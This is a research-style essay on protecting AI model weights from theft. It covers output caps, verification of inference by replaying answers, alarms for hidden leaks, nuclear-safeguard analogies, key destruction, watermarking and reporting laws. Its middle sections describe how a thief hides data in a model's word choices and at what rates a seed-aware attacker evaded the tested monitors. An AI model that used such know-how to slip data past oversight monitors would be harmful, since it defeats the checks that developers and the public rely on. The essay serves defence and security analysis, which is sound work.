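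The great advantage of a hard cap over an alarm is that nobody has to recognize the attack. In 2026, OpenAI's staff misjudged an early warning about agents in its research network, and according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, one of Anthropic's test incidents went undetected for about three months. A ten-day transfer would have finished long before then. Neither incident was a weight theft, though, and a company may watch its weights more closely than its tests.

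However, a cap can also fail without anyone noticing. If the company sets it so that a one-terabyte theft takes two years, and a thief compresses the model 16-fold, the theft takes 46 days. The cap still works as designed, but the company overestimated the size of a usable copy. An alarm would then be the only remaining protection, and 46 days would give the company a reasonable chance of getting one in time.

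A hard cap is therefore the better main defence for a model that only a company's own staff use, with alarms as a backup in case the cap is too high. For a popular public service, no workable cap can rule out theft, so the company has to rely on alarms. A cap is still worth having because it moves the deadline later.

Greenblatt suggests keeping the limit outside the attacker's control by using several independent devices to measure the outgoing data, and a cable that physically cannot carry more than a certain amount. The devices could be built from different hardware so that they don't all share one hidden flaw. The measurements would also have to account for less obvious signals, such as information hidden in the timing of messages.

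### Ways around the limit

A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and network limits don't apply to it. Greenblatt suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups and watch one another. An attacker might still drill through a wall, or hide a small robot in the building during construction to carry the data out later. Greenblatt considers forcing attackers into such schemes a big improvement, and it probably is. A thief with a drive has to leave the building, so the guards' way of calculating a deadline applies again until the drive is outside.

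The SL5 draft requires any transfer too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, including transfers of weights between two enclaves. Authorized copies of the model may therefore leave the building, and their safety then depends on the encryption and on who holds the keys. The draft also warns that the rule may make it impractical to train a model across several sites.

Many models are also stored in more than one company's data centres, so a ten-day transfer time at one site is little help if a thief can copy the same weights from another in 13 minutes. Anthropic's February report lists its main models as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique posted online, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage must therefore also cover spies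 at those three companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples it published in 2025 include audit logs and protection against insiders but not limits on outgoing data, although the list may not be complete.

Some valuable secrets are too small for any limit on outgoing data to protect. The code and research methods behind a model could help a rival build its own, and they may be no larger than a few minutes of ordinary traffic. An attacker who has taken over the servers might not need to remove anything, and could run the model there without the usual monitoring. Greenblatt considers this less serious than losing the weights, and the company can end it by regaining control of its servers.

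## Can a hidden leak be detected before a usable copy has left?

An inference server has to send out answers, however low the limit on its outgoing data. An intruder who controls the server can hide stolen data in those answers by choosing among words that would all read naturally, so the defender has to detect the theft in traffic that looks ordinary.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a 2024 forum post, proposed passing all outgoing text through a small language model and blocking text to which the model assigned a low probability. Commenters objected that hidden data can fit within the normal unpredictability of language, so the text need not look odd. The filter would still reduce how much hidden data fits into each answer. To do better, the company has to check whether an answer is the one its server should have given, not just whether it is plausible.

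### Replaying the answers

*Inference verification* means re-running a model's answers on a trusted machine to check that the server produced them honestly. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a *seed*, a starting value that fully determines them. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should pick the same tokens every time.

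*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) builds a defence on this. A separate system records every prompt, answer and seed. A verification server, out of the intruder's reach, replays a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that the seed does not explain.

The verifier reads the whole recorded answer at once instead of generating it again, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the recorded text before it. One changed token therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions. Reading the answer is also three to five times faster than generating it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same method.

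### Why honest machines disagree

Honest replays sometimes produce different tokens, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong. Computers round numbers, which can make (a + b) + c come out slightly different from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

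*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the researchers' own machine. Much of this variation therefore seems to come from the conditions of a busy service, which a company can partly control.

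According to Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens still match on replay, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. The match gets worse when the server and the verifier use different types of chip.

### A 200-fold slowdown

Rinberg and colleagues' verifier estimates how likely honest noise was to produce each token under the recorded seed. It labels a token safe if that likelihood is high enough. Otherwise, it labels the token "suspicious" if the model had ranked it high and "dangerous" if the model had ranked it low.

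This limits the leak however the thief encodes the data. A position can carry no information if the verifier would accept only one token there, one bit if it would accept two, and three bits if it would accept eight. The average over all positions is the most a thief could send per position without using a token the verifier would reject.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts each. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked token could carry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) convert this into bits in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A free choice among about 152,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bits. A theft that would take one day without checks would therefore take more than 200 days.

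That comparison overstates how much the defence slows a thief, because its baseline is a server that sends nothing but stolen data. Such a server's answers would be gibberish, and customers would notice. A thief who was already disguising the data as normal text would be slowed by a smaller factor.

The number of days also depends on the traffic. Part of the paper assumes that a service sends a terabyte of text a day, which is roughly 220 billion tokens at about 36 bits of plain text per token. If each token carried 17 hidden bits, a one-terabyte model would take about two days to leave. At 0.5% of that rate, it would take more than 400 days. But Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run the model), each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster would leak 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in under three days. They describe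 this as the worst case, since every chip is busy and the thief controls every answer.

The paper's headline result has a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, so fewer than one honest token in 10,000 counts as dangerous. For a large service that handles 220 billion tokens a day, that could still mean up to 22 million false flags a day. An example in the appendix uses a looser false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a leak of just under one bit per token, which would guarantee a slowdown of only about 16-fold.

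### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Verification forces a thief to leak the data slowly or get caught. The defender's task then depends on how slow the leak is.

A fast theft changes so many tokens that replayed answers differ from the recorded ones far more than normal noise allows. Replaying a sample that contains a handful of altered answers would therefore expose it. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is only 0.0025% of a day's traffic.

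An intermediate theft makes each answer only slightly more irregular than usual, so no single answer justifies an alarm, though a long run of answers might.

In a slow theft, the altered answers contain no more mismatches when replayed than unaltered ones do, so checking more of them doesn't help. The company then has to hope that the model is out of date before the copy is complete.

### Adding up weak evidence

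Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens into one alarm. This is difficult because the monitor runs continuously, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a company that runs it daily has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a detection method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs. Counting answers with a mismatch is nearly useless, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. But honest mismatches cluster where two tokens were nearly tied. In the closest ties, roughly 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the top token had a wide lead. A mismatch despite a wide lead is therefore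 unlikely to come from rounding.

The monitor asks of each answer whether it contains a mismatch where the winner led by at least a certain margin. It uses seven margins, starting from zero, and keeps a running score for each. Every score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A - q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ works like the size of a bet. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers, and sets it to zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than q.

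Suppose q is 10%. The largest bet the method allows is then 5, which multiplies the score by 5.5 when the mismatch occurs and by 0.5 when it doesn't. On an honest server, the expected multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score is not expected to rise. If an attack raises the mismatch frequency to 50%, the score typically grows by a factor of about 1.66 per answer and passes 200 after about 11 answers.

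The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. That chance accounts for half a percentage point of the false-alarm limit. The other half point covers the chance that one of the estimates of q is too low.

### How the alarm performed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models. One attacker cannot see the seed, so its changes often fall where honest mismatches are rare. The other knows the seed and can make its changes resemble honest noise. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a pool of 250.

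Against the less informed attacker, all 1,000 streams for every model raised an alarm, at a median of 6 to 14 answers, and none of the honest streams did. A simpler alarm, tested for comparison, goes off at the first token that the older method calls dangerous. It missed this attack in every stream and went off on at least 98% of the honest streams. False alarms were expected, because 250 answers contain tens of thousands of tokens and even a 0.01% error rate yields several false flags. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule, so the comparison shows only that the scores need to be combined carefully.

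The better informed attacker was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, a leak of 0.026 bits per token raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token raised no alarms in 250 answers. This model and OLMoE-1B-7B, which was also hard to protect, produce more honest mismatches, including some at wide margins, which makes it easier for the thief to hide. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Four models are too few to tell whether that design is the cause.

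The 1,000 streams contain the same 250 answers in different orders. They test whether the order matters, but they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate attacks would be.

More data from honest traffic would probably make the monitor more sensitive. The researchers estimated each q from only 125 answers. Even if a given kind of mismatch appeared in none of them, the method's upper limit for its rate in honest answers would be 5.6%. With 10,000 answers, that limit would fall to 0.07%. The extra data would help most with mismatches that are rare in honest traffic, and would do little against a thief who imitates the common ones.

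### What has leaked by the time of the alarm

The amount of data leaked before the alarm is the number of answers sent by then, 14 in this case, times the tokens in each answer, times the hidden bits per token. The table gives this amount for the less informed attacker, assuming that altered answers are as long as honest answers to the same prompts.

| Model | Median answers before the alarm | Tokens per answer | Hidden bits per token | Bits leaked |
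|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 209 | 0.10 | 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 318 | 0.16 | 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 447 | 0.18 | 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 279 | 0.12 | 470 |

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so even the largest of these losses is less than a ten-billionth of the model. (The bits per token are theoretical estimates of what the attack could carry, so the real losses may be smaller.)

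The same alarm can come too late to protect a small secret. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, and on three of the four models, more than that has leaked by the median alarm. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, needs only the key to use them. Rinberg and colleagues warn about this route, and it is a good reason to keep such keys away from any server that handles user requests.

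The table's figures also depend on the company replaying every answer and stopping the leak at once. If it replays one answer in 100, the 14 answers before the alarm become about 1,400, and the loss on Qwen3-30B-A3B rises to about 47,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, which is still trivial.

When an alarm is this quick, nearly all of the data lost by the time the leak is contained escapes during the response. Suppose the thief is using all the answers of a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 0.12 hidden bits per token, and staff need an hour to stop the leak. About 140 megabytes would leak in that hour. On the fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, it would be about 22 gigabytes, which is around 2% of a one-terabyte model and more than a third of a copy compressed 16-fold. The company would therefore reduce the loss more by blocking the suspect servers automatically than by detecting the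 leak a few answers sooner.

### Leaks that raise no alarm

The better-informed attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked about 2,100 bits over 250 answers without raising an alarm. Nobody tested what happens beyond 250 answers. The evidence should eventually build up if the leak pushes the mismatch rate even slightly above q, but otherwise the monitor could run for years without raising an alarm.

The remaining protection is the time a slow leak needs to carry out a whole model. The next table shows how long a one-terabyte model would take to leak if every answer carried hidden data, at 0.1 bits per token (roughly the ceiling from Rinberg and colleagues) and at 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected.

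| Hidden bits per token | Copy size | Service sending 1 terabyte of text a day | Fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Full | 360 days | 2.3 days |
| 0.1 | Compressed 16-fold | 23 days | 3.5 hours |
| 0.03 | Full | 1,200 days | 7.7 days |
| 0.03 | Compressed 16-fold | 75 days | 12 hours |

Compressing the weights 16-fold would likewise shorten the 200-day theft to 12.5 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* came close to that ratio on a small model. A service with a billion users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would fall between the two columns. At 0.1 bits per token, it would leak a full copy in about 8 days and a compressed one in about 12 hours.

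These times are short partly because the thief uses every answer. A thief who controls a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. But the range shows that verification alone does not make a hidden theft take longer than the life of a model. It has to be combined with a limit on outgoing data, which determines how many tokens the thief can use.

### Making honest servers agree

A company can also try to eliminate the noise. If an honest server and its verifier always computed exactly the same numbers, the thief could not disguise a leak as noise, and the first mismatch would prove a fault or an attack. Cankaya and colleagues list this first among their remedies for data hidden in a model's text.

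Serving programs offer "deterministic" modes that give a request the same result whatever else is in its batch, but until recently these modes were slow. Xin and colleagues found that they took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, published in November 2026, fixes in advance the few choices that would otherwise vary with the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, also describes calculations that do not depend on the batch, with minimal loss of speed.

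Some modes described as deterministic still produce different scores when a verifier rechecks an answer. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model computes while writing an answer with those it computes while reading the same answer back, as a verifier does. For Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in all 384 comparisons, and the fourth matched in only 3. For Gemma3-4B, none of the four matched in every comparison. The test is stricter than a verifier needs, since a tiny difference in scores rarely changes the chosen token. The paper's own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes.

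Exact agreement requires the verifier to use the same chips, software and settings as the server it checks, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one may also let the intruder into the other. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verifier's code simple, because it doesn't need to be fast, but simpler code will probably round differently and bring back some of the noise. A company may therefore have to choose between a verifier that agrees closely with the server and one that is independent of it.

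### What the check depends on

The scheme assumes that the intruder has not reached the verifier. The verifier also holds a copy of the weights, so it is another place to steal them from. It is easier to protect than an inference server, though, because it serves no customers and only has to send out its verdicts. A very low limit on its outgoing data would cause the company little disruption.

Replay also fails if an intruder can log one answer and send another. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that taps the cables leaving a data centre and computes a fingerprint of all the traffic, so that nobody can later substitute a different record. It would also release data on a fixed schedule to stop a thief from signalling through the timing of messages. They designed it for checking compliance with international agreements, where the suspect is the data centre's operator, and it still needs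 practical tests.

The intruder must also be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will sample. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues doubt that the seed would stay secret on a fully compromised server, which is why they tested the better informed attacker. Keeping the random choice of tokens on a separate machine would help. Withholding the token probabilities that some services return with their answers might also help, since both tested attacks need them, although a slower attack could work without them.

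The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, model, chips and software resemble those of the calibration period, and changes in traffic are perhaps the most common threat to it. If a company launches a coding tool and its users' prompts change, mismatches unrelated to theft may become more common and set off the alarm. They may also become rarer, which would let a thief leak more data without setting it off. The company has to recalibrate after each such change, using traffic from a server it knows isn't leaking data. If the traffic used for recalibration already contains a leak, the monitor will treat that leak as normal.

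The published tests also used far smaller models than those a thief would most want. In the alarm tests, prompts were at most 512 tokens long and each server handled one request at a time. A busy service is likely to be noisier. The three papers on replay and alarms share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, so the central results have come from a small group of researchers.

The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. If reading is three to five times as fast as writing, replaying every answer would add very roughly 20% to 33% to the computation needed to produce them, and replaying one in 100 would add a third of a percent at most. Cryptographic proof, the alternative that requires the least trust, is far slower. It lets anyone check an answer without holding the weights, but in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single run of Llama-2-70B with its proof took about 13.9 hours, including 46 seconds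 to check the proof.

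## What is detection worth after a complete copy has left?

A thief can copy a whole model slowly enough to raise no alarm, or may finish a fast theft before anyone looks at the alarm. Either way, the developer may first learn of the loss weeks later, from an audit, a tip or a ransom demand, when it can no longer recover the copy.

One view is that once a complete copy has left, the deadline has passed and the alarm merely records the company's failure to keep the weights in. There are good reasons for this view. Anything the company does next helps only if the thief waits before using the model, and the company neither controls nor knows how long that wait will be. Giving credit for late alarms also makes a poor defence look good, because a company that discovered every theft a month late could truthfully report that it had detected all of them. Analysts judge nuclear sites by this strict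 rule even though guards have some chance of recovering a stolen canister, so there is little reason to be more lenient about weights.

The opposing view is that a stolen model does no harm until the thief uses it, for instance to build a rival product or to break into hospitals, and that can take time. Detection can also help protect the company's next model. If two companies lose the same model on the same day and one finds out a week later, that company can fix the security hole. The other never finds out, so it leaves the hole open and loses its next model in the same way.

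These views conflict less than they seem to, since the first is about whether the defence worked and the second is about how much harm follows. But late detection can reduce that harm only if the defender can still do something useful, which depends on what the thief took and how soon they can use it.

### What late detection does for nuclear material

Nuclear plants have planned for late alarms for decades. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* describes a method from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, for evaluating *late detection*, which is detection that comes too late to prevent a theft. Late detection usually comes from material accounting, meaning the records, daily checks and inventories that show whether everything is where it should be. Detection is complete only when someone has worked out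 whether an error, a falsified record or a real theft caused the alarm.

Sicherman lists four uses for it, and they carry over to copied data unevenly.

| Use of late detection | Nuclear material | Readable copy of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of an alarm | Yes | Yes, while the logs last |
| Avoiding a wrong response to a hoax | Yes, by counting the material | Yes, by demanding samples |
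| Speeding recovery | Yes | Almost never |
| Assurance that no theft occurred | Yes, by a full inventory | Only with records of everything that left |

Finding the cause may matter even more for weights than for uranium, because the thief can come back for the next model. But finding it depends on speed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, warns that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so it expects companies to keep track of that information beforehand.

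An extortionist who claims to have stolen plutonium is easy to check, because the plant can count its plutonium. An AI company can instead ask the extortionist for a few thousand numbers from a part of the model that it picks at random. Someone who holds only half of the model would pass ten such requests about once in a thousand attempts. (A compressed copy would match only approximately, so the company would have to allow for that.)

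Assurance is the hardest to replace, because copying leaves every file in place. The nearest equivalent to a full inventory is a record of all outgoing data. If an isolated group of servers has sent out 20 gigabytes since the company installed its model, and the smallest usable copy is 62.5 gigabytes, nobody can have taken a complete copy through the recorded connections. A popular service sends out far more than 62.5 gigabytes in a day, so this method works only for models with few users.

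### How quickly repeated checks find a theft

Sicherman's method estimates the chance of late detection as the days pass. For each recurring check, such as a monthly inventory, experts estimate two numbers. P₁ is the chance that the first check after the theft reveals it, and P₂ is the chance that the second check does so if the first did not. With T as the interval between checks, the chance of detection by time t can be written as

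P(t) = 1 - (1 - P₁)^((t/T)^b)

The analyst chooses b so that the formula gives the right answer after two checks. During the first interval after the theft, the chance of detection instead rises in a straight line from zero to P₁, because the theft could have happened at any point between two checks.

The second estimate matters because an insider whose false records went undetected in the first inventory will probably go undetected in the next one too. The table shows two monthly checks that are equally good the first time.

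| Checks since the theft | P₁ = 0.5, P₂ = 0.5 | P₁ = 0.5, P₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% |
| 3 | 88% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% |

The same thing would happen to a company that searches its logs every month after an intruder has altered them. Adding a different kind of check would help much more. If two independent checks each have a 50% chance of revealing the theft, running both for one month is as likely to reveal it as running the check in the middle column for two months.

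In *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials*, Durán and Wyss use such checks against insiders who move material out of a plant past one layer of security at a time, perhaps with long gaps. They treat the theft as a race between the insider's progress and the next check that finds something missing. If the check comes first, the plant goes on alert and guards have a better chance of catching the insider at the next layer. Durán and Wyss expect the method to help most with slow or interrupted thefts.

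Slow thefts of weights offer the same opportunity, because an alarm that comes too late to stop the first pieces from leaving may still come in time to stop the last ones, so that the thief never has a usable copy. For this to work, the company has to keep a running record of the data that leaves.

All of this gives the chance of detection by a certain day, but not the value of detection by then. Sicherman acknowledges that deciding how much better it is to detect in two days than in three requires a separate model of the value of time.

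### The IAEA's timeliness goals

International nuclear inspections are a close parallel to detecting a theft after a complete copy has left. IAEA inspectors check that governments are not diverting material from peaceful uses into weapons. They have no guards to stop a diversion, and the suspect may be the government that controls the plant. Their alarm is useful if it comes before that government has a bomb, while other countries can still react. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the risk of early detection also deters governments from trying.

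The glossary ties timely detection to *conversion time*, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The 2001 edition also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material taken | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds and unirradiated mixtures of these | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
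| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are less strict than they look. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, with longer times acceptable for some countries. For metal, the goal is three to four times the conversion time. A government that removed metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, which the conversion time doesn't include, but that leaves only a thin margin for timely detection.

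*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) already reported a broad range of opinion among specialists on how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need. Each IAEA inspection goal has a timeliness part and a quantity part. The quantity part covers whether anyone diverted enough material for a weapon over the whole accounting period. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, says the IAEA gives more weight to quantity in practice.

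The comparison with weights works up to a point. The IAEA's "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, corresponds to a usable copy, and conversion time corresponds to the time until the thief can run the model. To estimate conversion time, the IAEA assumes that the government has already built and tested everything else it needs. The equivalent assumption for weights is that the thief has the chips, the software and the model's architecture ready before the theft.

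A thief like that can convert the stolen copy into a working model within hours. A full-size copy only has to be loaded. A heavily compressed copy first needs training to repair it, which took 1 billion tokens for the small model in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the same repair on a model with 500 billion parameters would take 3 × 10²¹ operations. A thief with 1,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in about two hours. If the larger model needed 100 times as much repair, the work would take about nine days.

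Under the IAEA's assumptions, the pessimists are mostly right because very little time passes between the theft and the first use. More time passes if the thief still has to find chips, write software or arrange a buyer.

The comparison with plutonium also understates the consequences of detecting stolen weights late. A government that diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium has enough for roughly one weapon and must divert more to build a second, whereas one stolen copy of a model can be duplicated for any number of users.

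### The deadlines that remain

Four later events can still serve as deadlines, and each calls for different work.

The earliest remaining deadline is usually the thief's first use of the model. Large models need many expensive chips, which a thief without any would have to rent or buy. If the company warns cloud providers before then, they could look for customers running the stolen model, though it is unclear how reliably they could recognize it. A government with its own data centres can run the model without a cloud provider, so meeting this deadline may not help against the most capable thieves.

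The next deadline is before copies spread to other people, and it has passed once the weights are on a public file-sharing network. This deadline matters most with criminals who plan to sell. If police reach the thief before the sale, they may seize the only copy, although they cannot be sure that no others exist. A government that stole the weights has its own reasons to guard them closely, so its copy might not spread for a long time.

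A third aim is to protect likely victims before the thief attacks them. An AI developer usually doesn't know whom to warn, as a bank would after losing customer records, but it does know what its model is good at. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use the copy it still has to search widely used programs and get the flaws fixed first.

Finally, the model goes out of date. That may end most of the commercial harm, because a rival gains little from an old model. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a better model appears, unless defences against the weapon have improved.

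Suppose the thief will first use the model 21 days after the theft, and protecting the likely victims takes 14 days. The company must then discover the theft by day 7 to finish before the attacks begin. Under Sicherman's method, monthly audits that each have a 50% chance of revealing the theft have only about a 12% chance of doing so by day 7. Equally good weekly audits would have a 50% chance.

The company would not know that it had 21 days. If the first use is equally likely at any time from day 0 to day 42, the average is still 21 days, but the chance of finishing in time falls gradually the later the company discovers the theft. It finishes in time in two thirds of cases if it discovers the theft on the day it happens, in half if it does so on day 7, in one third on day 14, and in none on day 28.

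How much a missed deadline matters depends on the kind of harm. If the thief wants the model for a single devastating attack, protection completed a day after the attack is worthless. If the thief does harm at a steady rate, late protection still prevents some of it. Suppose the harm is spread evenly from day 21 to day 180, when the model goes out of date, and the protective work prevents 40% of the harm that would otherwise occur after the work is finished.

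| Discovery | Protection complete | Share of all harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | Day 21 | 40% |
| Day 14 | Day 28 | 38% |
| Day 60 | Day 74 | 27% |
| Day 122 | Day 136 | 11% |
| Day 166 or later | Day 180 or later | None |

Missing the day-7 deadline by a week barely reduces the benefit of detection here, but would eliminate it if the harm came from a single attack on day 21. The 40% is invented, and the true figure could be far lower for a model with many possible uses. Stopping the theft would have prevented all of the harm whatever the true figure is, so even the best late alarm in the table is worth less than half as much as one that comes in time to stop the theft.

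### Destroying the keys

The company's position is much better if the thief has only an encrypted copy, perhaps from a backup or a stolen drive. If the company destroys the keys before the thief gets one, the copy stays useless for as long as the encryption holds. The company can meet that deadline without finding the thief or the copy.

The company still needs to read its own weights, so it first re-encrypts its copies under a new key and then destroys the old key everywhere, including in backups. This is easy to get wrong because many storage systems encrypt the data with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Changing only the second key leaves the first in use, and a thief who later obtains the first can still decrypt the stolen copy.

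Key destruction protects stored weights and weights in transit between sites. It doesn't help if the thief copied the weights from a running inference server, which holds them in readable form.

A company can also replace and destroy its keys on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. If it does so every 30 days, a thief who steals an encrypted backup at a random moment has 15 days on average to steal the matching key. After that the copy is useless, even if nobody notices the theft. The company must re-encrypt terabytes of data every month, including every backup worth keeping, and one forgotten copy of an old key would defeat the scheme.

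### Marking the weights

A developer who finds a stolen copy will want to know where it came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested a *forensic watermark*, a hidden signature made of tiny changes to the weights. The 128-bit signature records when the developer made that copy and where, such as the data centre or server. An error-correcting code protects the signature against damage, and the method spreads the encoded signature over randomly chosen weights in a layer.

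One chip can compute the watermark in a tenth of a second once the weights and data are loaded, so a company could give every server its own mark and renew it often. The researchers trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the researchers recovered the whole signature without error.

This result is encouraging, but a serious thief would alter the model more than the test did. Repairing a heavily compressed copy took more than 800 times as much training, and compression also removes fine detail in the weights, where a watermark has to be hidden. The test covered a single layer and did not include attempts to remove the mark. A thief with copies from two servers could also compare them to find where the marks differ.

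The paper recommends watermarking over its other two defences because it is inexpensive and reasonably robust. The other two try to make theft harder, while a watermark can identify a stolen copy but not recover it. The developer can also detect the watermark only by examining the weights, which a thief who runs the model privately will never allow. Watermarking is most useful when a copy turns up in public, in a police seizure or as proof in an extortion attempt. Investigators can then use the date in the signature to decide which logs to read, and may be able to use the location to identify which vulnerability to fix.

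### Two thefts of hacking tools

Two American intelligence agencies lost collections of hacking tools in the 2010s. A thief can copy such tools, like model weights, and use them without the owner's systems. Only one of the agencies learned of its loss in time to warn anyone.

The first was the National Security Agency (NSA), which had a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on April 14. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England.

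The warning came far too late to protect the tool, but it was still extremely valuable. Everyone who installed the fix was safe from this way of spreading, and they had 59 days to do so before WannaCry, though many did not. Microsoft finished its part a month before publication, but millions of owners also had to update their machines. An estimate like the 14 days in the earlier example has to include that time.

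The danger also began before publication. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a group it called Buckeye began using versions of some NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec did not know how Buckeye got the tools, but Buckeye may have captured them during an NSA attack. The NSA's warning would have come about a year too late to prevent that use.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that its files had been stolen when WikiLeaks began publishing them, as Vault 7, on March 7, 2017. An employee had taken them in the spring of 2016, according to a CIA task force report that Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020. The task force concluded that the CIA might still not have known of the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and kept them secret. It put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is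 nearly 190 times the lower, so even after a long investigation, a victim may have little idea how much was copied.

Late detection had some uses here. Investigators found the cause, and in 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer. The network equipment maker Cisco studied the published documents, found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its switches, and fixed it. But the CIA could have warned Cisco nearly a year earlier if it had known of the theft, and the thief's side chose when the CIA found out.

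Someone who steals weights for private use would behave like the quiet foreign state in the task force's warning. The comparison with EternalBlue is also too hopeful in one respect, because a tool that exploits a single flaw becomes nearly worthless once everyone has installed the fix. A stolen model would keep working whatever updates other people installed, and its developer could at best remove some of its targets.

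### When the legal clocks start

A company whose weights are stolen may have to tell a government, which can warn others and help protect them. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to developers of the most heavily trained models. So does New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

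| Rule | When a weight theft counts | Clock starts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | With or without injury | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days |

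Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

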